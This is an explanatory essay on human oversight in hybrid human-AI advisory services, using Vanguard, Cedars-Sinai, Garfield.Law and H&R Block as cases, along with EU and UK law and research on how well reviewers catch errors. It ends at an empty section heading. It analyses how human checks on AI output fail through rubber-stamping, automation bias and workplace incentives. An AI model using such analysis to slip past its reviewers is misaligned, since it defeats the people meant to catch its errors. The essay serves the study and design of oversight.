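# How human oversight is used in hybrid human-AI advisory services

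## What is a hybrid advisory service, and what is its human for?

In a hybrid advisory service, software produces advice for a client and a person has some part in delivering, approving or taking responsibility for it. The client may want help with a pension, an infection, an unpaid invoice or a tax return. The service's human layer is everyone in it who deals with the client or with the software's advice. It includes advisers, who talk to the client about the advice, and reviewers, who check the advice and may never meet the client.

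The American fund company Vanguard sells an investment service called Personal Advisor, which runs on robo-adviser technology. Vanguard's *Smart technology. Powerful advice* explains that an algorithm chooses the client's investments and manages the money. The client can also consult a human adviser. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) describes the Los Angeles hospital group's virtual clinic, where an AI model interviews the patient, asking 25 questions in five minutes on average, and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides.

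In law, Garfield.Law helps businesses in England and Wales recover small debts, using software to draft the letters and court papers. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised it in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm, on the basis that named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. In tax, H&R Block (2026) offers a service in which clients complete their own returns online and can ask an AI assistant questions. A tax professional then checks the return against the source documents, signs it and files it.

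### How automated investing acquired people

Many robo-advisers began by promising advice without a human adviser but had hired people by the end of the 2010s. Vanguard's service included human advisers from the start. Vanguard opened Personal Advisor Services to the public in May 2015, after a pilot of more than two years that had brought in $17 billion (InvestmentNews, *Vanguard officially launches its robo adviser, drops minimum investment to $50,000*, 2015). *For the best customer experience, human touch plus technology*, an account from inside the company published by The Enterprisers Project, describes the service as automated investing with a "much-needed human touch".

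Vanguard's competitors disagreed about whether they would have to add human advisers too. In InvestmentNews' *Vanguard launches online investment advice, drops minimum investment to $50,000*, Mike Kane of the online platform Hedgeable predicted that Vanguard would force the plainer robo-advisers to do so. Adam Nash, who ran the robo-adviser Wealthfront, replied that younger investors preferred full automation. Kane turned out to be mostly right. Betterment, which had begun as all-digital, launched one plan with a yearly planning call and another with unlimited human advice, according to Reuters' *Robo Advisor Betterment Adds Human Touch* (2017). Later that year it let every account holder text an adviser, while Wealthfront stayed fully automated. *Robos That Come With a Human Touch* (Huang, 2026) describes hybrid services as still gaining popularity over digital-only ones.

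Companies offered human advisers largely because customers wanted them. Financial Engines, which manages retirement savings, had run an adviser call centre since 2001 and widened access to it around the time of Vanguard's launch. In InvestmentNews' *Financial Engines to offer more access to human advisers*, a vice president cited demand from savers and from the employers who sponsor retirement plans, and added that savers make better decisions when advisers are involved. An analyst in the same article saw the move as a way to stand out from competitors. In 2017, Quartz described the industry as looking for the mix of human and algorithm that makes clients most comfortable. Hiring advisers to take clients' calls does not mean that anyone has been hired to check the algorithm.

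### One case and five places to stand

Garfield is worth following in detail because its founder, the litigator Philip Young, has occupied several of the possible positions himself. He got the idea from his brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber. A plumber whose customer will not pay uploads the invoice, and the contract if there is one. The software checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether the debtor looks solvent. It then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and the plumber reviews the facts in the draft before it goes out. If the debtor replies with excuses, the software drafts an answer. It can go on to issue a claim, apply for judgment in default and prepare the trial bundle. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes this sequence.

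Now suppose that the software has the deadline wrong and the claim is already out of time. Who could stop it?

In principle, the plumber could catch the system's mistakes, because Garfield takes no step without the client's approval. It therefore has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or give approval before the system's output takes effect. But the plumber came to Garfield because they lacked legal knowledge. In Young's division of the work, the client supplies the facts and the system supplies the procedure and recommendations. A client without legal knowledge can correct a wrong date but will probably miss a wrong rule. Catching legal errors is therefore left to people at the firm, and there are five positions from which they can do it.

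A human can explain the advice to the client. Nobody does this at Garfield, where *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) notes that users have no dealings with a human lawyer. At Vanguard, it is the most visible part of the human advisers' work. An adviser who explains advice has no formal duty to check it, but the conversation may reveal facts that the software never had. Joshua Pevnick, a senior author of a study of the Cedars-Sinai clinic, said that its physicians were better than the AI at getting a complete history from patients and adapting their recommendations to it. An adviser speaking to the plumber by phone might learn that the invoice is a reissue of a much older one.

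A person can approve the advice before it takes effect, a step usually called sign-off. H&R Block's professional does this for each return that a client submits for review. Young told the Law Gazette at Garfield's launch that he was personally checking all outputs. What matters most to the plumber is whether a letter waited for Young's approval or went out while he was still reading, and neither that report nor the one in Legal Futures makes this clear.

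A person can handle escalated cases, which are those that the software, a rule or the client refers to a human. By July 2026, according to Wooff, Young was reviewing AI-generated content, handling escalations and dealing with exceptional circumstances. The plumber's claim reaches him this way only if something flags it as unusual. If the software miscalculates a deadline with full confidence, the error may not be flagged.

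A person can audit a sample of the service's work afterwards. The Law Gazette observed that Young could not keep checking everything if the system became widely used, and he planned to move to what he called a "risk-based sampling approach". An audit will usually come too late to help the plumber, but it can protect later clients if the firm fixes the software when the auditor finds an error.

Finally, a person can handle the complaint after the plumber has noticed the error, or at least the loss. The named solicitors must answer for the error and the firm must carry insurance, so oversight at this stage offers a remedy for bad advice that nobody stopped.

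Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce legal and contractual duties. They also point out that one person can fill several of these roles. For example, a radiologist who corrects a faulty AI report and then tells the developers about the pattern has worked in both the real-time and systemic layers.

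### The Mills Review's five roles

Regulators have begun to use another set of terms, which classifies human roles by how much the software does on its own. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an "autonomy spectrum" of five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool. A collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant receives the AI's comparisons and recommendations, then decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared. An observer monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits.

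The roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from a system's capability. A developer can require even a very capable system to consult its user before every action.

The table matches the five places to the nearest of these roles, with examples that Mills gives for financial firms.

| Where the person stands | Can this person still stop the advice? | Nearest role | Example from Mills |
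|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the advice | Yes, with authority to change it | Consultant | AI compares products across the market; an adviser directs and signs off |
| Approving it beforehand | Yes | Approver | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing |
| Taking escalated cases | Yes, in the cases that arrive | Consultant or approver | AI recommends lending decisions; underwriters guide edge cases |
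| Auditing a sample afterwards | Rarely | Observer | AI resolves customer service requests; staff review quality |
| Handling complaints | No | Observer | AI resolves customer service requests; staff review complaints |

Mills's roles match the rows of the table only loosely. Operator and collaborator have no row because in those roles a person still produces the advice with the software's help, like the adviser who has an AI tool draft a letter explaining why a product suits the client. The human in Mills's scheme can also be either a member of staff or the customer. A saver who authorises each transfer between accounts and a trained analyst both count as approvers, although they are not equally likely to spot a mistake.

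"Consultant" is the least clearly defined of the five roles. In Mills's executive summary the consultant decides, but in the fuller account the consultant "gives guidance". Feng and colleagues use the weaker meaning, in which the consultant can comment and request changes but may have no direct means of taking over. An adviser with that role might therefore have full authority over the advice or almost none. The approver's formal authority is clearer, but Feng and colleagues treat it as an open question how designers can keep approvals from becoming meaningless. The name of a role indicates how much work the software does, but not whether the person in the role catches anything.

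### Oversight and reassurance

Meaningful oversight is review by someone who sees the case, can recognise an error, and has the power and the will to correct it. This is a plainer version of the account in Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and set four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A mere observer fails this test, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections.
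- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's attention drifts, however good their intentions.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

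A service needs to meet all four conditions to have effective oversight. Good intentions are perhaps the easiest condition to take for granted, because a professional reviewer presumably wants to catch errors. But Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

Reassurance is the effect a human's presence has on the client's trust, comfort or loyalty, apart from any effect on the advice. Companies advertise it. Intuit (2025), which makes the TurboTax software, markets its experts to customers "seeking the trust, confidence, and reassurance of a tax expert". H&R Block describes its review as a "hybrid model" for people who want digital efficiency but "seek professional confidence".

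The same H&R Block employee also looks for errors, missed savings and likely audit triggers, so one person can provide both oversight and reassurance. But the client sees only a signature and can't tell from it how carefully the employee checked the return. A service could therefore cut the checking and still provide most of the reassurance.

Reassurance still has value of its own. InvestmentNews listed market volatility among the subjects that Financial Engines' clients could raise with an adviser. An adviser who talks a frightened saver out of selling in a crash may help more than any correction to the portfolio would, without changing the algorithm's advice. Similarly, a patient who trusts the physician may finish the course of treatment. But an adviser can reassure a client about wrong advice as easily as about right advice. If a friendly adviser persuades a client to act on an error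 the client would otherwise have questioned, the human layer has done harm. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, which arises when an organisation gives people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means.

### How much wrong advice does a reviewer stop?

Three quantities decide the matter, and they multiply:

**share of wrong advice stopped = share that reaches a reviewer × detection rate × share of detected errors corrected**

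The detection rate is the share of wrong advice shown to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The last two terms correspond to monitoring and intervening, the two activities that Gaube and colleagues place at the centre of oversight.

In a hypothetical service, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer reads all 1,000, spots 40% of the errors and corrects every error spotted. The share of errors stopped is 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the reviewer stops 20 errors and 30 reach clients. If the service instead sends the reviewer only flagged cases, and these contain half the errors, the share stopped falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The reviewer then stops 10 errors and 40 reach clients, although the reviewer is as good as before. Even a flawless reviewer could stop no more than 25, because the other 25 are in cases the reviewer never sees.

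The share of errors that reaches a reviewer differs from the escalation rate, which is the share of all cases that the software passes to a person. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 50 errors, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors they see. If the software flags 100 cases, the escalation rate is 10%, however many errors those cases contain. If they contain 25 errors, the reviewer stops 10 by reading a tenth of the cases, which is a good use of their time. If the flags are no better than chance, the 100 cases contain about five errors and the reviewer stops about two.

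The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change advice that was right, as they sometimes do. In the example, 950 recommendations are right. A reviewer who replaces 2% of them with wrong ones introduces 19 errors, which almost cancels the benefit of stopping 20 errors by reading everything. Gaube and colleagues therefore reserve their most demanding standard, synergy, for oversight in which people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone. The formula also gives a missed allergy the same weight as a poor choice of savings account.

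### Why an override rate proves little

Measuring a detection rate takes some effort, because somebody has to establish independently which advice was wrong. The override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which the person changes or rejects the software's advice, is much easier to get because a firm can compute it from its ordinary records. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are vigilant, and a low one could mean either that they are rubber-stamping the advice or that the advice is good.

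Three firms could report the same override rate of 2%, or 20 overrides in 1,000 cases, even if their reviewers differ in how well they catch errors. At the first firm, the software makes 20 errors and the reviewer overrides all of them, so none reach clients. At the second, the software makes 50 errors and the reviewer overrides only 20, so 30 reach clients. At the third, the reviewer changes 20 good recommendations and catches no errors.

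In symbols, let *e* be the software's error rate, *d* the detection rate, *c* the share of detected errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right advice that the reviewer changes. Then

**override rate = *e* × *d* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f***

One observed number cannot determine four unknowns, and trends have the same problem. A falling override rate may mean that the software has improved, or that reviewers have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions with less scrutiny than they need.

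*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to the Cedars-Sinai clinic from the summer of 2024. The AI's initial recommendations agreed with the physician's final ones in 262 visits, or 56.8%. The remaining 43.2% cannot all be counted as overrides, because physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions and nobody knows how often they did.

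Other physicians graded the recommendations and rated the AI's and the treating physician's equal in 67.9% of visits, the AI's better in 20.8% and the physician's better in 11.3%. The AI's lead deserves some caution because the graders knew which recommendations came from the AI, all the visits came from one clinic, and K Health, which developed the AI, funded the study. Even so, if the treating physicians had read the AI's advice and rejected it in the 43.2% of visits where the two differed, then by these grades they made the recommendation worse more often than better. If they had not read it, the 43.2% only measures how often two separate opinions differed, and the physicians were not reviewing the AI's advice at all.

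## What does the law require the human to do?

Suppose an online service advises a saver to move a pension into an unsuitable fund. The law might involve a person in three ways. A right to reach a person lets the saver talk to someone instead of a chatbot. A right to review lets the saver have someone at the firm re-examine a decision. A duty to oversee requires the firm to have someone watching the software, whether or not the saver complains.

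Of the three, only the right to review requires someone to look again at the saver's case, and only if the saver asks. By then, the pension may already have moved. A firm could satisfy the right to reach a person with a call-centre worker who had no part in the recommendation. A duty to oversee may cover only staffing and design. The rules that come closest to requiring a check on each piece of advice before the client gets it are narrow and apply only to particular professions.

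### Talking to someone

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, has applied since 19 June 2026. It requires firms to explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it fits their needs and finances. If a firm gives this explanation through online tools such as chatbots, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before the contract is concluded, and in justified cases afterwards.

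The directive requires the employee to help the consumer understand the contract. The employee need not rework the software's recommendation or have the power to change it, so the directive guarantees less than the word "intervention" suggests.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, but it regulates decisions rather than advice as such. Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based "solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition with three exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national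 law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Human review therefore matters at two points, which LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) distinguishes when discussing the UK's similar former rules. If someone properly reviews a decision before it takes effect, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. If nobody does, the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards. A lender can either review every refusal in advance or, if an exception applies, wait for applicants to object, though many who are wrongly refused presumably never will.

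A firm cannot avoid the article by having an employee sit in front of the software and click "approve". European data protection authorities' guidelines on the GDPR, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be more than a token gesture.

The EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the bureau had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau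 could have avoided explaining the score by saying that it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

If an adviser or underwriter in a hybrid service nearly always follows the software, a court applying the SCHUFA judgment might find that the software made the decision, even if a person signed it. But SCHUFA concerned a company deciding about somebody else's loan. A saver who accepts a robo-adviser's recommendation is deciding about their own money, so it is less clear that anyone has subjected them to a decision. A good deal of advice, including bad advice, may therefore fall outside Article 22.

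Where the article does apply, ignoring it can lead to a large fine. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and for failing to inform drivers properly about this. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. The authority treated the decisions as fully automated, which made the case simpler than if an employee had approved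 each suspension after only a brief look.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive regime based on safeguards.

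A British firm without a meaningful human reviewer is not necessarily breaking the law. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive information, which includes health data. To automate a significant decision that uses such data, the firm needs either the person's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. An automated clinic would find this much harder to satisfy than an automated lender.

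The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone judging the matter to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations about what counts. For now the fullest account is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that the Information Commission succeeded in September 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

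- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to be meaningfully involved in every decision. The ICO says spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The founder of Garfield, a debt-recovery firm, planned to move from checking every output to checking a sample. If one of the firm's outputs counted as a significant decision about a debtor, cases outside the sample would lack meaningful human involvement. The plumber who enters the facts would not count as meaningfully involved either, because the guidance excludes people who only enter data into a system or only designed it.

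The ICO also defines a decision broadly. Its draft treats even a streaming service's film recommendation as an automated decision, though usually not a significant one. By the same reasoning, software that recommends a pension transfer has made a decision, and one that could well have a significant effect on the saver's finances. The client's freedom to refuse might count against that conclusion. If the broad reading stands, British data protection law will cover more automated advice than the SCHUFA judgment clearly does.

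Practice seems to vary a good deal. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The AI Act's overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes a duty to oversee that does not wait for anyone to complain. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

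- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The list resembles Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, except that it contains little about the overseer's intentions. It consists mostly of things that overseers must be *able* to do. Article 14 does not generally oblige anyone to read each output before it reaches the person affected. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could arguably comply by having competent staff who monitor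 the system's performance and have the power to reverse its outputs, and still send out thousands of assessments that none of them has read.

Most of the services in the previous section would fall outside Article 14 even if they operated in the EU. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. It does not include investment recommendations or tax returns. It covers certain AI tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's software for drafting letters to debtors. Medical software can also count as high-risk without being on the list, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

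The duty does not apply yet either. Obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for the listed uses, including credit assessment, as 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, which include medical devices. A bank that scores borrowers with AI therefore does not have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

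### Answering for the advice

Professional rules make someone answerable for the advice and mostly leave that person to decide how much checking is prudent. Solicitors in England and Wales must provide a competent service and remain accountable for work done through people they supervise, and at Garfield they are also accountable for the software. Under EU investment rules, the firm is responsible for judging whether a recommendation suits the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. In the United States, a paid tax preparer must sign the return and can face a penalty if it understates the tax by taking an unreasonable position.

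Liability of this kind gives professionals a reason to look for errors, especially large ones that a client is likely to notice. It gives them less reason to look for errors that nobody is likely to discover. A professional who expects one complaint in a thousand cases may sensibly insure against it and check very little.

Some American states require professionals to review what AI produces. Illinois passed an act in August 2025 that bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may generate treatment recommendations or plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. A Texas law that took effect the following month lets practitioners use AI to suggest a diagnosis or course of treatment if they act within their licence, tell the patient they are using AI and review the records it creates. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its prescribing rules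 for AI pilot programmes.

The Illinois act comes very close to requiring a person to check the advice itself, because a specified kind of professional must review each plan before it takes effect. However, the requirement can't ensure that a therapist will notice what is wrong with a plan.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this gap prevents the whole approach from providing the protection it promises. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they depend on people to do things the evidence shows they do badly. Reviewers accept the algorithm's mistakes and override its correct outputs.

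Green's second and more original step is to argue that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy by pointing to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, blame falls on that official rather than the people who bought or built the system.

How much damage this does depends on what would have happened without the requirement. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier stops 20 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the service would have launched anyway, the reviewer spares 20 clients from wrong advice. But if regulators allowed the launch only because there was a reviewer, and the human advisers whom the software replaced had made 10 errors per 1,000 cases, the number of clients who get wrong advice rises from 10 to 30.

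The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a real case that fits the argument. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments that were sometimes unsafe. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agrees with Green that organisations use human oversight as a safety net to justify defective algorithms. It adds that relying on oversight in this way can discourage them from testing the software properly.

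Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could examine and reject its case. This suits government departments better than private advice firms, which have no comparable public process, but a regulator could demand the same evidence before licensing a firm.

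### The case for requiring a human anyway

The simplest reply to Green is that the alternative to a mediocre reviewer is often no reviewer. Uber's drivers lost their income without anyone reviewing their cases, and even a hurried employee might have noticed some of the plainest mistakes. Reviewers can also have information that the software lacks. The Dutch authority gives the example of a misplaced comma in a sum, which an algorithm flags as fraud but a person recognises as a typing error. In another of its examples, an address field is empty because the person has a protected address. Humans can easily catch these errors, which may differ from the subtle ones behind Green's pessimism.

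Another reply is that past oversight failed for reasons an employer can change. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued. Neither case is good evidence that people cannot review an algorithm's work, because managers gave staff strong reasons not to.

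The data protection bodies have therefore tried to specify what makes human intervention real. In its consultation text of March 2025, which preceded final guidelines that July, the Dutch authority says reviewers should be able to consider relevant facts that the algorithm ignored. If they have no room to do so, the decision may still count as solely automated. Reviewers also need enough knowledge to make the decision themselves and a general grasp of how the algorithm reaches its results. They must have enough time for each case as well, and a daily quota can leave them too little.

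Reviewers must have authority in practice as well as on paper. The Dutch authority gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been shown how to correct the system. In the other, an insurer's intermediary tells reviewers not to find for policyholders too often, which discourages them from acting on wrongly rejected claims they may be able to spot. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An adviser whose employer profits from a recommendation is in much the same position.

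The EDPS says that when reviewers rely heavily on the software, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and design its oversight accordingly. This is design advice rather than an interpretation of the law, but it follows the same logic as SCHUFA.

In 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. Some items concern the reviewer's position, such as a cap on cases per shift and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, more than one person should check high-stakes decisions independently. Other items would produce the evidence that Green finds missing. These include tracking the error detection rate as well as how often reviewers override the system, and regularly inserting artificial errors to see whether reviewers notice. Planted errors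 measure detection directly because the tester knows which cases are wrong.

The checklist also addresses Green's worry about legitimising bad software. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until someone has fixed it. Green and the EDPS both want proof that the software is sound and that the reviewer adds something. Green would make an agency supply that proof before launch, whereas the EDPS offers its checklist as a voluntary self-assessment. The GDPR, the UK Act and the AI Act do not set a detection rate that reviewers must reach.

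## What do human advisers do in automated investment services?

The law mostly leaves investment firms to decide what their human advisers do. Vanguard let economists study more than four years of records from its hybrid service, and they found that the choice of adviser clearly affected whether clients stayed but had almost no effect on how their money was invested.

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) identify the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services in *Algorithm Aversion*, an early draft with data from January 2014 to March 2018. Their later paper, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025), gives a fuller account. The team has ties to Vanguard. Fiona Greig works there, Stephen Utkus did research there until 2020, and Alberto Rossi is an unpaid consultant to the company, which gives him access to the data, as Rossi and Utkus disclose in a related paper.

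### Who did what at Vanguard

The average client was 64 years old, had held an account with the company for more than 13 years and had about $758,000 in the service. New clients gave their age, income, investment horizon and preferences. The algorithm then drew up a financial plan and placed each client on one of five glide paths, which set the mix of shares and bonds. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, another study of the service, reports a fee of 0.30% of assets or less.

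To finish signing up, clients had to book a call with an adviser, who explained the plan. Advisers then helped with matters such as tax, debts and estate planning. Clients who committed more money had their own adviser, while the others shared a pool of advisers. Brookings' *Robo-advice* describes much the same human role in hybrid services in general. It adds that firms offer human contact to attract people who do not trust algorithms enough to rely on them alone.

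Greig and colleagues tested whether the advisers also influenced clients' investments. They first predicted clients' monthly returns from the market's return and the share of each client's money in equities, which together explained more than 75% of the variation. They then added the identity of each client's adviser, which would have improved the predictions if some advisers had been steering clients into riskier or better portfolios. Adding this information made virtually no difference, and they concluded that individual advisers played virtually no role in allocating clients' money.

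### Sorting advisers by the clients they keep

Vanguard assigned each new client an adviser who was free for the first call and had room for more clients. The assignment was close to random because it did not depend on how good the adviser was or how nervous the client was. So if one adviser's clients left more often than another's, the adviser was probably the reason.

To grade the advisers, Greig and colleagues calculated a score for each pairing of client and adviser:

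**retention score = the adviser's other clients who stayed ÷ all the adviser's other clients**

Economists call this a leave-one-out measure. If the score included the client being studied, each departure would lower the adviser's score and then seem to confirm that clients of low-scoring advisers leave. The researchers split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. The two groups' clients were similar, with average ages of 64.5 and 65.7, for example, and adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

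After one year, 96.2% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 95.5% of those with low-retention advisers. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%. At any given time, a client with a high-retention adviser was about 25% less likely to quit than one with a low-retention adviser.

The gap widened after losses, as these monthly quit rates show:

| Client's adviser | After a month without a loss | After a month with a loss |
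|---|---|---|
| High-retention | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Low-retention | 0.45% | 0.58% |

Greig and colleagues contradict themselves about which clients the adviser matters to most. They write in their introduction that the effects are stronger for people who joined recently, which would fit the idea that advisers teach newcomers what to expect. But in their results, the gap in monthly quit rates grew more after a loss among longer-standing clients (by 0.19 percentage points) than among newer ones (by 0.12 points). This difference is small enough to be chance, so length of enrolment is poor evidence for any account of how advisers keep clients.

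### More meetings and fewer doubts

According to the meeting logs, high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, and low-retention advisers spent 115. Advisers scheduled most of the meetings, and clients in the two groups asked for about the same amount of time. Both groups of advisers seem to have held the regular check-ins Vanguard required, but the high-retention advisers arranged more meetings beyond these. The low-retention advisers spent more time with their clients when markets were bad, but by then it was apparently too late to persuade all of them to stay.

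Clients of high-retention advisers also spent less time on the service's website, 401 minutes a year compared with 467. Greig and colleagues take this as a sign that the advisers had explained the service well. This saves clients time if their plans are sound, but it also gives them about an hour less each year to notice any mistakes.

Vanguard interviewed more than 95% of the clients who left. The most common reason, given by 29%, was that they wanted to manage their own money, and another 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients of low-retention advisers were more likely to give these two reasons, while clients of high-retention advisers were more likely to mention costs and performance. Those who left low-retention advisers were also 50% more likely to stay with Vanguard and invest for themselves. They seem to have objected to the automated service rather than to Vanguard,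 and their advisers had failed to persuade them of its value.

### Pricing the reassurance

To estimate what good advisers are worth, Greig and colleagues built a model of a client who decides each month whether to stay. The client receives an extra return, whose true size is uncertain, and a monthly benefit unrelated to wealth, such as the comfort of being looked after. The client revises their belief about the extra return as results come in:

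**new belief = old belief + *k* × (this month's extra return − old belief)**

*k* is smaller for clients who are already more confident. An adviser can raise the client's confidence or the monthly benefit. In the model, more confidence makes clients less sensitive to poor returns, while a larger benefit makes them less likely to leave at any level of returns. The authors could therefore use the pattern of departures to estimate the two effects separately.

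They estimate that a high-retention adviser gives a new client as much confidence as about 20 years of past returns, and a low-retention adviser as much as 12 years. If the service then earns two percentage points less than expected in the first month, the more confident client lowers their expected monthly return by about 0.008 percentage points and the less confident client by 0.014. Both changes are tiny, and in the model confidence alone is worth only about 0.4% of the client's initial wealth. The full gain from having a high-retention adviser is 9.6% of initial wealth, and nearly all of it depends on the monthly benefit.

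For a client with $500,000, 9.6% is $48,000, but the client would not receive much of this as money. The model estimates the monthly benefit from clients' decisions to stay. If an adviser persuaded clients to stay with a useless service, the model would count this as a gain for them. The model also assumes that people who leave earn about 2.5% a year less, which is the raw gap in returns between advised clients and people who managed their own money. Some of the people who managed their own money kept everything in cash for months at a time, so the service probably did not cause the whole gap.

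Vanguard's own gain is easier to interpret because it consists of fees. Greig and colleagues put it at 0.26% of the client's assets in their introduction, but their detailed results imply only 0.16%, because future fees are worth 2.11% of assets with a high-retention adviser and 1.95% with a low-retention one. These percentages are present values of all future fees, not yearly gains.

On $500,000, 0.16% is $800. If the difference comes from the 18 extra minutes of meetings a year, that is four and a half extra hours over the 15 years that the model's average client invests. The company would then earn nearly $180 for each extra hour, which gives it a reason to pay an adviser to reassure clients even if the adviser never corrects a plan.

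### Would a corrected plan have shown up?

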